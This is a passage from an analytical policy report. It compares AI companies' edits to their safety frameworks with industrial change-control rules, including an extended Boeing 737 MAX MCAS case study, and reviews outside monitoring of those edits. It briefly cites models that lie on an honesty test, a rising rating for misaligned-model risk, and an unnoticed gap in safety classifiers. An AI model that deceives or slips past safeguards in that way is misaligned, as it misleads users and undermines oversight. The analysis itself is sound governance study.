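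The FDA recommends telling users that a device has a plan and that updates may change how it performs. As the maker carries out changes, it should update the label to describe them, give the device's current performance and say how users will learn of changes, for example through a version history. Public summaries should also describe the planned changes, the testing methods and the performance requirements, leaving out trade secrets where appropriate. Outsiders could then compare an update with standards the company set before building it.

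These plans suit software whose maker can specify both the changes and the tests in advance. Specifying them is harder for generative AI, which can produce many kinds of answer to open-ended questions. In an August 2026 discussion paper, FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to assess the risks of medical devices that use generative AI, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards.

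## The revised flight control software of the Boeing 737 MAX

In March 2016, Boeing increased the power of one flight control function on its new airliner, the 737 MAX, while the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was still deciding whether to certify the aircraft. Several decisions about the function were based on its earlier, weaker design, and nobody fully reconsidered them. The function later contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

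The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was software in the flight control computer. Boeing added it because the MAX's engines were larger and mounted in a different position, which changed how the aircraft handled in some conditions. A sensor on the side of the fuselage measured the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If that angle was too high, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, a movable surface on the tail, to push the nose down without a command from the pilots.

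### What Boeing first told the FAA

Boeing applied in 2012 to certify the MAX as a modified version of the existing 737. Under the FAA's Changed Product Rule, a manufacturer must show that the changed parts of an aircraft, and the areas those changes affect, meet the applicable standards. Unaffected areas don't need a new assessment. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, found in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that Boeing and the FAA had followed this rule.

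But the rule didn't cover the angle-of-attack sensors. Boeing hadn't changed them and MCAS didn't affect them, so they counted as an unaffected area. MCAS depended on them, however, so a faulty sensor could now make it move the tail. The panel recommended that the FAA also examine "areas affecting a change".

MCAS received little attention at first. Insurance Journal (2020) reported that a 482-slide presentation to the FAA in May 2012 contained two lines of text about it. The early version worked only in high-speed manoeuvres that airline pilots rarely perform, and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees.

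Boeing also had a commercial reason to avoid drawing attention to MCAS. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report*, which the committee's Democratic majority staff published in September 2020, quotes the minutes of a 2013 meeting at which Boeing employees worried that presenting MCAS as new would make certification and pilot training more demanding. They decided to describe it to outsiders as an addition to the existing Speed Trim system. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving to the MAX. Southwest had 200 firm orders, so the requirement could have cost Boeing at least $200 million.

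### From 0.6 to 2.5 degrees

Test pilots then found that the MAX handled poorly near a stall at low speed. On 30 March 2016, the programme's general manager and chief project engineer approved a redesign that extended MCAS to low-speed flight. The redesigned MCAS could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees each time it activated, about four times as far as before.

The new limit made the design's safety depend much more on how quickly pilots reacted. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, and Boeing assumed a pilot would respond to a false activation within four seconds. By then the stabiliser would have moved just over one degree, which Boeing thought a pilot could easily overcome.

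At that speed, MCAS would reach the old limit of 0.6 degrees in about 2.2 seconds, before the four seconds Boeing assumed a pilot would take to respond. Even a pilot who took ten seconds would face no more movement than that from a single activation. Under the new limit, MCAS could keep moving the stabiliser for about 9.3 seconds, so the same pilot would face the full 2.5 degrees. The redesign therefore made the four-second assumption essential, even for a single activation, where it had previously mattered little.

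Boeing already had evidence against that assumption. In a simulator test in November 2012, one of its pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to uncommanded stabiliser movement and judged the result "catastrophic". Another pilot, with help from a colleague, took about four seconds. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found the slow result in six versions of an internal Boeing document on MCAS, dated from 2015 to 2018. The version of 30 March 2016 contained both the new 2.5-degree limit and the old test result. Boeing had therefore updated its record of the design without reconsidering what the test implied for the stronger system.

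The four-second figure also lacked a clear scientific basis. FAA guidance for test flights generally allowed a pilot one second to recognise a fault and three to react, and manufacturers had adopted these times as a design assumption. The international panel found no studies supporting them. Test pilots know which fault is coming and how to respond, while an airline pilot on a routine flight doesn't expect a fault.

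### Decisions that outlived their assumptions

About three hours after Boeing's managers approved the redesign, the company's chief technical pilot for the 737 emailed an FAA official. He asked to remove MCAS from the flight crew operations manual and training materials, because it "only operates WAY outside of the normal operating envelope". The official agreed without knowing about the redesign. House investigators could not establish whether the Boeing pilot knew about it.

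That was one of several decisions that rested on the weaker version of MCAS or on untested beliefs about pilots.

| Decision | What it rested on | What happened after the redesign |
|---|---|---|
| The FAA doesn't review MCAS in detail | MCAS would rarely activate | FAA engineers first examined it closely after the first crash |
| The FAA lets Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual | Pilots would hardly ever encounter it | Boeing still defended the omission three months after the first crash |
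| Boeing judges that pilots can handle a false activation | They would respond within about four seconds | Boeing did no new analysis of single or multiple failures |
| Boeing connects MCAS to one sensor at a time | A false activation wasn't dangerous enough to require a second | Boeing kept the single sensor |

The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing hadn't updated its certification plans or its preliminary system safety assessment to describe the low-speed function of MCAS. Boeing's description of MCAS was also spread across several documents, many of them revisions of papers for the previous 737. The FAA received only a summary of Boeing's hazard assessment, and important assumptions remained in internal documents.

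Boeing did submit later safety assessments. The FAA originally intended to approve the two most relevant ones itself, covering the stabiliser and the flight control computer. It accepted the stabiliser assessment in December 2016 but delegated the approval to Boeing. In January 2017, it rejected the flight control computer assessment because some information needed correcting, and delegated that approval too. It certified the aircraft in March 2017. A draft FAA review after the first crash concluded that an independent reviewer could not have understood the whole system from the safety assessment.

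The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020) quotes the Transportation Department's inspector general, who found that FAA flight-test staff knew MCAS had become more powerful. Key certification engineers and the staff who approved pilot training, whose decisions depended on this information, told the inspector general that they did not know.

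Boeing had a similar problem internally. The chief project engineer approved the redesign without knowing that MCAS used one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond. He told the House investigators that he had relied on his engineers' advice. At least four Boeing employees authorised to do certification work for the FAA had seen the test result, and the investigators found no sign that any of them told the agency about it.

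Like a nuclear operator screening its own modifications, Boeing made the first judgment about whether its change mattered. An effective process would have linked each approval to the assumptions behind it. When Boeing increased the stabilizer movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, FAA engineers would then have reviewed the hazard assessment again, and the training specialists would have reconsidered the decision about the manual.

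### One sensor and repeated activation

The MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side. MCAS used only one on any given flight, so it could not detect an error by comparing their readings. Birds and ground equipment can damage such sensors, and the House report cites at least 140 cases of damage on US aircraft since the early 1990s.

Boeing had built an earlier version of MCAS, with more safeguards, for a military tanker. It used at least two sensors, had less power to push the nose down and moved the stabiliser only once per activation. Tanker pilots could stop it by pulling back on the controls, whereas MAX pilots had to recognise a runaway stabiliser and use cutout switches. Because the two versions differed in design and purpose, the international panel thought Boeing should have presented the MAX version to the FAA as new.

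In December 2015, a Boeing engineer who also did certification work for the FAA asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, after the redesign, an engineer asked what would happen if the sensor's reading was faulty. A colleague incorrectly replied that MCAS "shuts down immediately".

A test flight that month exposed the second problem, which was that MCAS countered a pilot's attempts to adjust the stabiliser. An engineer asked whether this was a safety issue. A colleague thought it wasn't, except that a pilot could fight MCAS and "over time find themselves in a large mistrim", with the stabiliser badly out of position. At a meeting on 22 June, Boeing staff decided that false readings did not require a redesign and that their planned adjustments to MCAS needed no additional flight testing.

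Boeing later told the FAA that its engineers and test pilots had considered repeated activation "no worse than single unintended MCAS activation". This reasoning was in an email, and Boeing acknowledged that it was missing from the formal certification record. The omission was serious because the new limit applied to each activation, so two unopposed activations could move the stabiliser by up to 5 degrees, compared with 1.2 under the old design. In simulator tests after the first crash, Indonesian investigators found that two activations without a pilot response made the control column "too heavy" to move.

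The safety calculation was also weak because Boeing multiplied the probability of a system failure by a one-in-a-thousand probability that the aircraft would be in certain flight conditions. Boeing could then meet the target of one in ten million for a hazardous failure even if the system had a one-in-ten-thousand probability of failing. The Joint Authorities Technical Review called this approach non-standard. The approach is reasonable only if a false activation is less dangerous in ordinary flight, but in both crashes the false activations began soon after take-off.

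### The two crashes

Lion Air flight 610 crashed on 29 October 2018, 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had triggered MCAS more than 20 times. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 on board. Another false reading had triggered MCAS four times. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after several other countries had done so.

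Bad readings also triggered MCAS on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, but that crew landed safely. A third pilot, travelling in the cockpit, recognised what was happening and told the crew to use the cutout switches. Pilots could therefore overcome the fault, but this flight is weak evidence that an ordinary crew of two would do so in four seconds. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, found that the pilots' responses on all three flights differed from Boeing's assumptions. Boeing had not tested how the many simultaneous warnings from a failed sensor would affect a crew.

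The Lion Air crash had other causes besides MCAS. A mechanic had installed the refurbished sensor the day before, and the previous captain hadn't recorded in the maintenance log that his crew had used the cutout switches, so the next crew lacked a clue that might have helped them.

### What Boeing and its critics dispute

Boeing denied hiding MCAS. In a letter to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, it wrote that employees had repeatedly disclosed the system by name and had expressly called it "new". It also said it had told the FAA and foreign regulators many times that the final design covered low-speed flight, and that FAA staff had seen the expanded function in test flights. The committee accepted that Boeing had disclosed some of this and that MCAS was technically part of Speed Trim.

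The inspector general nevertheless found that Boeing had not submitted certification documents detailing the change. Both accounts can be true, because telling some FAA staff about a new function, or letting them see it on a test flight, does not update the documents that other staff use to judge its risks.

Sources also disagree about how far the failure lay with the rules or with the people applying them. The DOT inspector general's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but that limitations in it had led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. In a draft report after the first crash, the FAA found gaps in what Boeing had provided but no "noncompliances". The House report accuses Boeing of a "culture of concealment" but acknowledges that the company wasn't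 required to share the simulator result. In AJOT's *Ranking Members Graves, Graves Statement on the DOT Inspector General's Boeing 737*, two senior Republicans on the committee said that the process had been followed but that its assumptions needed re-examining.

The House investigators could not determine whether Boeing left MCAS out of the manual through deliberate deception or poor judgment, or whether it had coordinated the redesign with the request to change the manual. Boeing's chief executive said the company had wanted to avoid burdening pilots with details they didn't need. The 2013 minutes show that employees also wanted to avoid costs and further training.

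### How the aircraft and the rules changed

Boeing redesigned MCAS so that it would use both sensors and would not activate repeatedly. FAA (2021) listed the reliance on a single sensor and the repeated commands as the first two safety issues in its review of the aircraft's return to service. Boeing also agreed to describe MCAS in the pilots' manuals.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that, during certification, manufacturers highlight any functional change as early as possible, whatever its preliminary hazard rating, and that the FAA refuse descriptions of a change that are scattered across several documents. The first recommendation is particularly useful because the rating may rest on assumptions that the change has made false. The panel also wanted manufacturers to justify their assumptions about pilots' reaction times for each kind of failure.

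In December 2020, Congress adopted similar ideas in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers of large airliners must give the FAA the design details and failure modes of any system that can alter the flight path without a pilot's command. They must also disclose any later change in design or analysis that would materially alter what they submitted. The FAA must check at several points during certification whether changes have made a system novel or unusual. Pilots' manuals must explain how such systems work and what to do if they fail.

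These duties address the main failure in the MCAS case. The manufacturer must report any material departure from its earlier submission to the FAA, even if it thinks the new design is safe. The FAA still has to recognise which of its decisions the new information undermines.

During recertification, the FAA used simulator tests to recheck the assumptions about how quickly pilots respond to an MCAS failure. Senate Commerce Committee staff concluded that Boeing had inappropriately influenced those tests. In February 2021, two months after the act became law, the inspector general made 14 further recommendations, which the FAA accepted. AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021) reported that the inspector general still thought it "not clear" that the FAA's oversight could identify future safety concerns at Boeing.

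## AI policy edits judged by industrial change rules

Regulators of nuclear plants, medicines and medical devices ask different questions about a proposed change, but outsiders can ask an AI company four of them. Would the change make the policy less effective? Was the detail binding in advance? Which earlier version is the baseline? Who outside the company has to agree?

The table applies these questions to eight edits from earlier sections. Six loosened or may have loosened a policy, and two tightened one. None of the eight required an outsider's approval. Anthropic's board approved the company's edits in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which had no veto, and OpenAI and Google decided on theirs internally. The last column therefore shows what the nearest industrial rule would have required.

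| Edit | Would effectiveness fall? | Was the detail binding in advance? | Baseline | Nearest industrial rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic doubles its testing interval (2024) | Probably, unless better tests make up for the delay | Yes | Version 1.0, the original | Approval, unless Anthropic showed that the better tests compensated |
| Anthropic drops its promise to define the next safety level (2024–25) | Yes, because warning tests could come later | Yes | Version 2.0 for the log entry, though 2.0 had already dropped the promise | Approval |
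| Anthropic excludes more insiders (2025) | Yes, though Anthropic thought only slightly | Yes, but staff disagreed about its meaning | Version 2.1 | Approval for an emergency plan, perhaps only a written evaluation for plant equipment |
| OpenAI narrows its promise to test fine-tuned models (2025) | Yes, if a thief could steal and retrain a model | Yes | The beta | Approval, as when a drug maker deletes a test |
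| OpenAI adds a clause on rivals (2025) | Depends on whose risk one counts | Yes, the beta had no exception | The beta, though the changelog calls the edit a clarification | Approval |
| Anthropic redefines its research threshold (2026) | Unclear | Only through Anthropic's own judgment | The previous version, each time | Approval, unless Anthropic showed that the new wording missed nothing |
| Anthropic gives the trust new powers (2026) | No | No, the duty is new | Version 3.1 | A report afterwards |
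| Google requires approval before every external release (2025) | No | Yes, for general releases | Version 2.0 | A report afterwards |

The nuclear rules for equipment and for emergency plans lead to different verdicts on the insider footnote. Anthropic argued that the employees it excluded barely affected the total risk. An operator may act alone in changing its equipment if the added risk is minimal and it records why. It may not change its emergency plan alone on that basis. The emergency plan seems the closer match for an AI safety policy, which mostly describes what people will do when a model turns out to be dangerous.

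An edit that needs approval may still deserve it. For example, a regulator would probably have allowed the longer testing interval if Anthropic had first shown that its tests had improved. The eight edits were chosen for variety, so the six loosenings among them don't show how often companies loosen their policies.

### The two hardest entries

Anthropic's research threshold is hard to judge because a threshold can fail by being too high or too unclear. The July 2026 edit may have raised it by excluding cases where AI only offsets a slowdown elsewhere, but it also clarified a point that had confused readers. The emergency plan rule puts the burden of proof on the company, so Anthropic would have had to show that the new wording still covered everything the old wording covered. The old wording was too ambiguous for Anthropic to show this, so a regulator would have had to review the edit, and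 might well have approved it.

The definition also binds Anthropic weakly, because the company itself decides whether it has met the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, judged that Anthropic had already crossed it, though she had not worked on METR's study or seen the unredacted version. Four days later, Anthropic declared the threshold met. Zinner noticed that its filing dropped a sentence saying that it had designated none of its current models as exceeding the threshold. The omission makes it harder to tell whether the company thinks any existing model has crossed, and its rule on outside review depends on such a model.

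As a partial remedy, Anthropic writes in its policy that it "may be sensible" to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds with lighter safeguards. A simple test score could trigger these lighter safeguards without a contested judgment about the pace of progress.

Industrial rules count the risk from a company's own product, so a nuclear operator can't weaken its emergency plan because a neighbouring plant has a worse one. By that standard, OpenAI's clause on rivals plainly reduces its policy's effectiveness. OpenAI instead counts the overall risk to the public, which is easier to justify for AI than for nuclear power. An attacker who already gets help from a rival's model may not need OpenAI's, so the two risks overlap, while the risks of accidents at two reactors add up.

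The risk added by loosening OpenAI's safeguards depends on how many of the extra attackers could get the same help from the rival's model. Suppose the current safeguards let 2 would-be attackers through, and looser ones would let 20 through. If all 18 extra attackers could use the rival's model instead, the loosening adds almost no risk. If 5 of them couldn't, because that model isn't available in their country or is worse at the task, the loosening helps 5 more attackers. OpenAI makes this estimate alone. A regulator applying the industrial approach could at least demand the evidence for it before OpenAI loosened the safeguards.

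### Where the comparison breaks down

The nuclear rule on radiation doses works because the dose, the legal limit and the gap between them are all numbers. AI developers have no agreed equivalent. According to the blog review *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" between its first two Risk Reports. A reader can't tell from those labels whether the change used up a tenth of the remaining margin or most of it, so nobody can say whether an edit's effect is "minimal" in the nuclear sense.

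AI companies also usually don't need a regulator's approval. Anthropic thinks it would be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. The EU's AI Office comes closest, but it doesn't approve policies in advance. Creating a regulator with that power would only be a start, since inspectors with decades of institutional experience behind them looked at San Onofre's new steam generators and found no problem.

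A device maker's change plan depends on a pass mark meaning the same thing after ten updates, but an AI test may stop distinguishing between models while a plan that relies on it is still in force. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that the abilities most relevant to automating AI research are also getting harder to measure. According to the blog review of the August report, Anthropic's best task-based tests in this area have saturated, meaning that models score too high for the tests to tell them apart.

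The least obvious difference is that a reactor stays about as dangerous as when it was built, while each generation of AI models can do more. An AI policy can therefore become less effective even if nobody edits it. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. If its models start improving twice as fast, as Anthropic said in November that it expects, the same interval between reports will cover twice as much progress. Change control would not catch this because it reviews only proposed changes.

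### Whether strict control would make policies worse

One objection to applying these rules to AI policies is that they would keep bad details in force. Anthropic's first policy required a safety buffer that nobody knew how to measure, and an approval process might have kept that requirement in place for months. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* cites a related argument by the policy writer Dean Ball, who thinks that prescribing so little may be a strength of California's law because the technology changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards.

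Strict control could also lead companies to promise less. In August 2025, xAI published an unusually clear rule against deploying a model that lies more than half the time on the MASK test. A week later, according to Gallagher, it released a coding model that scored 71.9 percent, arguing that the limit didn't apply to coding models. A later model scored 49 percent, just under the limit. Critics could make this complaint only because xAI had published a number. The company would have avoided the criticism if it had promised only to keep its models "appropriately honest". Someone who follows AI companies' safety practices argued on a forum that a public list of broken promises discourages companies from making clear ones, and that a company that breaks some real commitments is often better than one that never makes any.

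Older industries have found partial answers, and the eight edits offer a rough way to test them.

Drug regulators and manufacturers agree on a list of binding details. Such a list would have helped with OpenAI's rule on fine-tuning, where the new text gives one case "for example" and leaves readers to guess what else it covers. It would have done little for the insider footnote, because everyone knew the standard was binding but staff disagreed about what it required. Anthropic's current policy already labels how binding each part is, but a company that writes its own labels can mark the burdensome parts as optional, whereas a drug regulator can refuse a list that does so.

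Change plans agreed in advance work best for missed deadlines and tests that are no longer useful. A plan could have let Anthropic finish a round of testing two weeks late if it published the reason. The three-day overrun in 2024 would then not have broken the rules, and Anthropic would have had less reason to double the interval. Similarly, a plan could let Larkfield, the invented company, replace its exam if it gave both the old and new exams to its last five models and set a new trigger that caught every model the old one caught.

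| Model | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old exam, trigger at 60% | 40% | 55% | 62% | 70% | 81% |
| New, harder exam | 20% | 31% | 38% | 45% | 58% |

The old exam flags models C, D and E, so Larkfield can set the new trigger anywhere up to 38 percent without outside consent. A trigger of 50 percent would let C and D through, so it would need that consent. Larkfield gets its better exam quickly but can't use the change to release models it had already found dangerous. The method fails if the old scores were inflated, for example because C had memorised leaked questions. It also can't handle a new idea about what to measure. Readers raised a question of this kind, about Anthropic's choice between researchers' productivity and the pace of progress, only after publication.

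A notice period would have mattered most for the insider footnote. Anthropic changed it on 14 May 2025 and released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May. With 30 days' notice, the new text would have taken effect on 13 June, so Anthropic would have had to meet the old standard for three weeks or delay the release. Either would have been a real burden, and if the old standard was as excessive as Anthropic believed, the public would have gained little safety, though it would have had time to object. As with warnings on drug labels, tightening should not require notice. But if only loosening required it, companies would have a reason to call every edit a clarification, so the safer rule is to require notice unless the edit clearly tightens the policy.

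Comparing each version with the original would have shown that the promise to define the next safety level was dropped and that Google's commitment to pause was removed in two steps. But the original can be a poor standard, and nobody should hold Anthropic forever to five placeholder tasks from 2023. The comparison is most useful as information, in a table that lists each old requirement and whether the company kept, moved, changed or dropped it. OpenAI could publish such a table when it finishes rewriting its framework, a revision Axios reported in August.

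A vague policy would pass through all four procedures unchanged because it has no binding details to list, no pass marks to preserve and little to loosen. Only a minimum standard for what a policy must contain, such as the EU Code's requirement for measurable risk tiers, addresses this problem.

### How rules erode without anyone intending it

Two studies of disasters explain how an organisation's protections can weaken without anyone intending it. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan examined why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 despite known trouble with the rubber rings that sealed the joints of its booster rockets. The joints were designed on the assumption that hot gas would not damage the rings. When engineers found damage after an early flight, they analysed it, decided that the ring still had a margin of safety, and accepted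 the risk. Later flights brought more damage, and NASA treated each safe return as evidence that the damage was tolerable. Challenger broke up soon after launch, killing all seven people on board.

Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance. She found that managers had largely followed NASA's procedures and hadn't knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. What they considered normal had shifted through a series of decisions that each looked reasonable compared with the last.

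Scott Snook, a US Army officer and organisational scholar, described a different process in *Friendly Fire* (2000). He called it practical drift, in which local habits gradually separate from written procedure until one group's safety depends on a rule that another group no longer follows. He studied a case from April 1994, when two American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. The written rules required fighters to check the area before any other aircraft entered, but Army helicopter crews had long been going in earlier, which suited their work and had caused no trouble. The fighter pilots relied on the written rules and expected no friendly aircraft there.

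Vaughan's account of normalization fits edits to a policy's text. Anthropic finished its tests three days late, nothing bad happened, and it relaxed the deadline. Mowshowitz expects companies to change a threshold when a model crosses it harmlessly, which would be normalization in an AI policy. He also expects them to act on a model that is obviously risky but technically below the threshold, so he doesn't think judgment always weakens protection. The AI record is too short to establish how common either pattern is, and a few harmless crossings followed by edits could also mean that the original thresholds were too low.

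Practical drift doesn't change a policy's text, so a redline can't reveal it. The August Risk Report contains a possible example. Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that screen for dangerous requests and answers, and said it hadn't noticed the gap earlier. This may have been a mistake rather than a habit that had spread, but the danger is like the one over Iraq, because people elsewhere in the company would have assumed that the filters were working. Anthropic's policy requires it to keep its practices in line with what its Risk Reports describe or report any noteworthy deviation. That rule can't help with a deviation nobody has found, and finding one requires someone to test the safeguards directly.

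### What outside monitoring catches

People outside the companies monitor safety policies in several ways, and human readers have found most of the important changes so far. Readers who knew what to look for found two of them. Fortune (2025) reported OpenAI's clause on rivals the day after publication and found safety experts divided over the changes, and a former employee noticed the narrower promise on fine-tuning.

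The Midas Project's Watchtower tracker covers both policy changes and apparent violations. One case concerns Google's February 2026 update to Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode, which scored 84.6 percent on the ARC-AGI-2 reasoning test, against 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework at the time required new evaluations after "a material increase in performance". According to Gallagher, a spokesperson first said that Deep Think ran on the older model, so that model's evaluations applied, and later added that Google had done further safety evaluations. A week after the Deep Think update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation, and the Midas Project inferred that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along.

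Google said more in response to the questions than it had at first, but it did not publish the evaluations. Two months later, version 3.1 of the framework narrowed the disputed rule by adding a condition. No public evidence shows that the dispute led to the edit. But a tracker would have needed to record both violations and changes in wording to capture the dispute and the edit.

Ratings give companies a reason to be specific, because vague policies score badly. But Stelling and colleagues used 65 weighted criteria, and a single edit can easily go unnoticed in the total score. If the criteria counted equally, a company that lost all its credit on one of them would drop by about 1.5 points out of 100. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a simpler list, gives the date of each policy's last update but doesn't describe what changed.

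Automated comparison covers far more documents. Open Terms Archive has checked 56 documents from 12 AI providers twice a day since November 2025. With an archive like this, outsiders could detect a company replacing a file under the same version number, as Meta did in 2025, without relying on the company's own records. ConductAtlas' *AI governance observatory* tracks 59 AI platforms and has detected substantive changes in commercial terms. In September 2026, for example, it flagged that Mistral AI had narrowed the circumstances in which customers could object to updates.

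ConductAtlas has a much weaker record on safety pages. None of eleven changes it flagged in 2026 on two OpenAI pages appears to have altered a safety rule. One page presents the company's legal framework and the other describes its approach to safety. Most of the changes involved links to other articles or the word "Loading". ConductAtlas (2026) recorded an update to the framework in July when OpenAI swapped one recommended article for another. In May, ConductAtlas (2026) reported that three sentences about testing and feedback had been removed from the safety page, but the removed text was mostly repetition and notices about unsupported video. The service rated such changes as low in severity, so a subscriber could filter many of them out.

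The eleven flags are not a complete count or a random sample. Even if they were random, finding no substantive changes among them would be compatible with nearly a quarter of all flags being substantive. The larger problem is that ConductAtlas (2026) compared versions of an eight-sentence web page that links to OpenAI's framework, not versions of the framework itself, which OpenAI could rewrite without changing the page. The observatory still lists monitoring for Google DeepMind as "pending".

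Researchers can also monitor how models behave instead of tracking changes in policy text. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, built a system that repeatedly tests which topics models refuse to write about, using more than 400 social issues. They found that it could detect changes in company policy, including some that the companies hadn't announced. Applied to safety filters, the same approach could reveal that a filter had stopped blocking questions about weapons, which comparing documents would not show. Researchers would need a safe way to ask such questions repeatedly.

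Reviewers with inside access can do more. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR then published an updated review that anticipated changes to the report, and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public version accordingly. This is about the best result outside monitoring has achieved, and it depended on Anthropic's cooperation throughout.

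### Proposals for amending safety policies

Published proposals give little guidance on how a company should amend its policy. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, asks companies in its *Issue Brief* to specify a process for updates, including any events that would trigger one and any special approvals. It adds that they "should also consider noting" when they will publish material revisions. A company that followed this advice would at least tell readers who can approve an edit. But the brief qualifies nearly every step with "as appropriate" or "may", and it doesn't ask companies to give reasons, compare versions or consult anyone outside the company.

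METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template built mainly on the EU Code with additions from California's law, goes into more detail. Its section on updates covers what should trigger a reassessment and what it should contain, a changelog, and a review at least once a year. METR published the November version side by side with the August one, with a key showing whether each passage comes from the Code, California's law or neither. This is a useful model because readers can see what changed and which passages the company would be legally free to drop. METR doesn't present the template as its ideal policy, or as enough to make the risks acceptable.

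Neither document gives an outsider the power to refuse an edit. A short public comment period, suggested on the forum after the insider footnote, wouldn't either, though it would cost little and a company could adopt it immediately.

Gallagher wants someone other than the companies to write the standards. She points to financial accounting in the United States, where an expert nonprofit writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees it. She also cites a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, in which a government would set the outcomes it wants and license competing private bodies to develop the technical methods. This answers both halves of the objection to strict control, because specialists could quickly replace a test that was no longer useful and a company couldn't escape by promising less. But if companies choose which body supervises them, the competing bodies have a reason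 to be lenient, so the system would depend on how closely the government watches them. No such system exists for AI, and in March 2026 the White House recommended overriding state AI laws without proposing federal requirements for safety policies.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation on risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on the speed of AI-driven research, and the overall pace of development. Anthropic has already begun working with embedded evaluators, and Amodei wants them to have access much like an employee's. They could notice what redlines miss, such as a test swapped for an easier one or a safeguard that has stopped working. But none of the five areas covers how a company may change its own safety policy. Unless the law also gave someone the power to refuse a change, an evaluator who saw Anthropic preparing to loosen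 a rule could only object.
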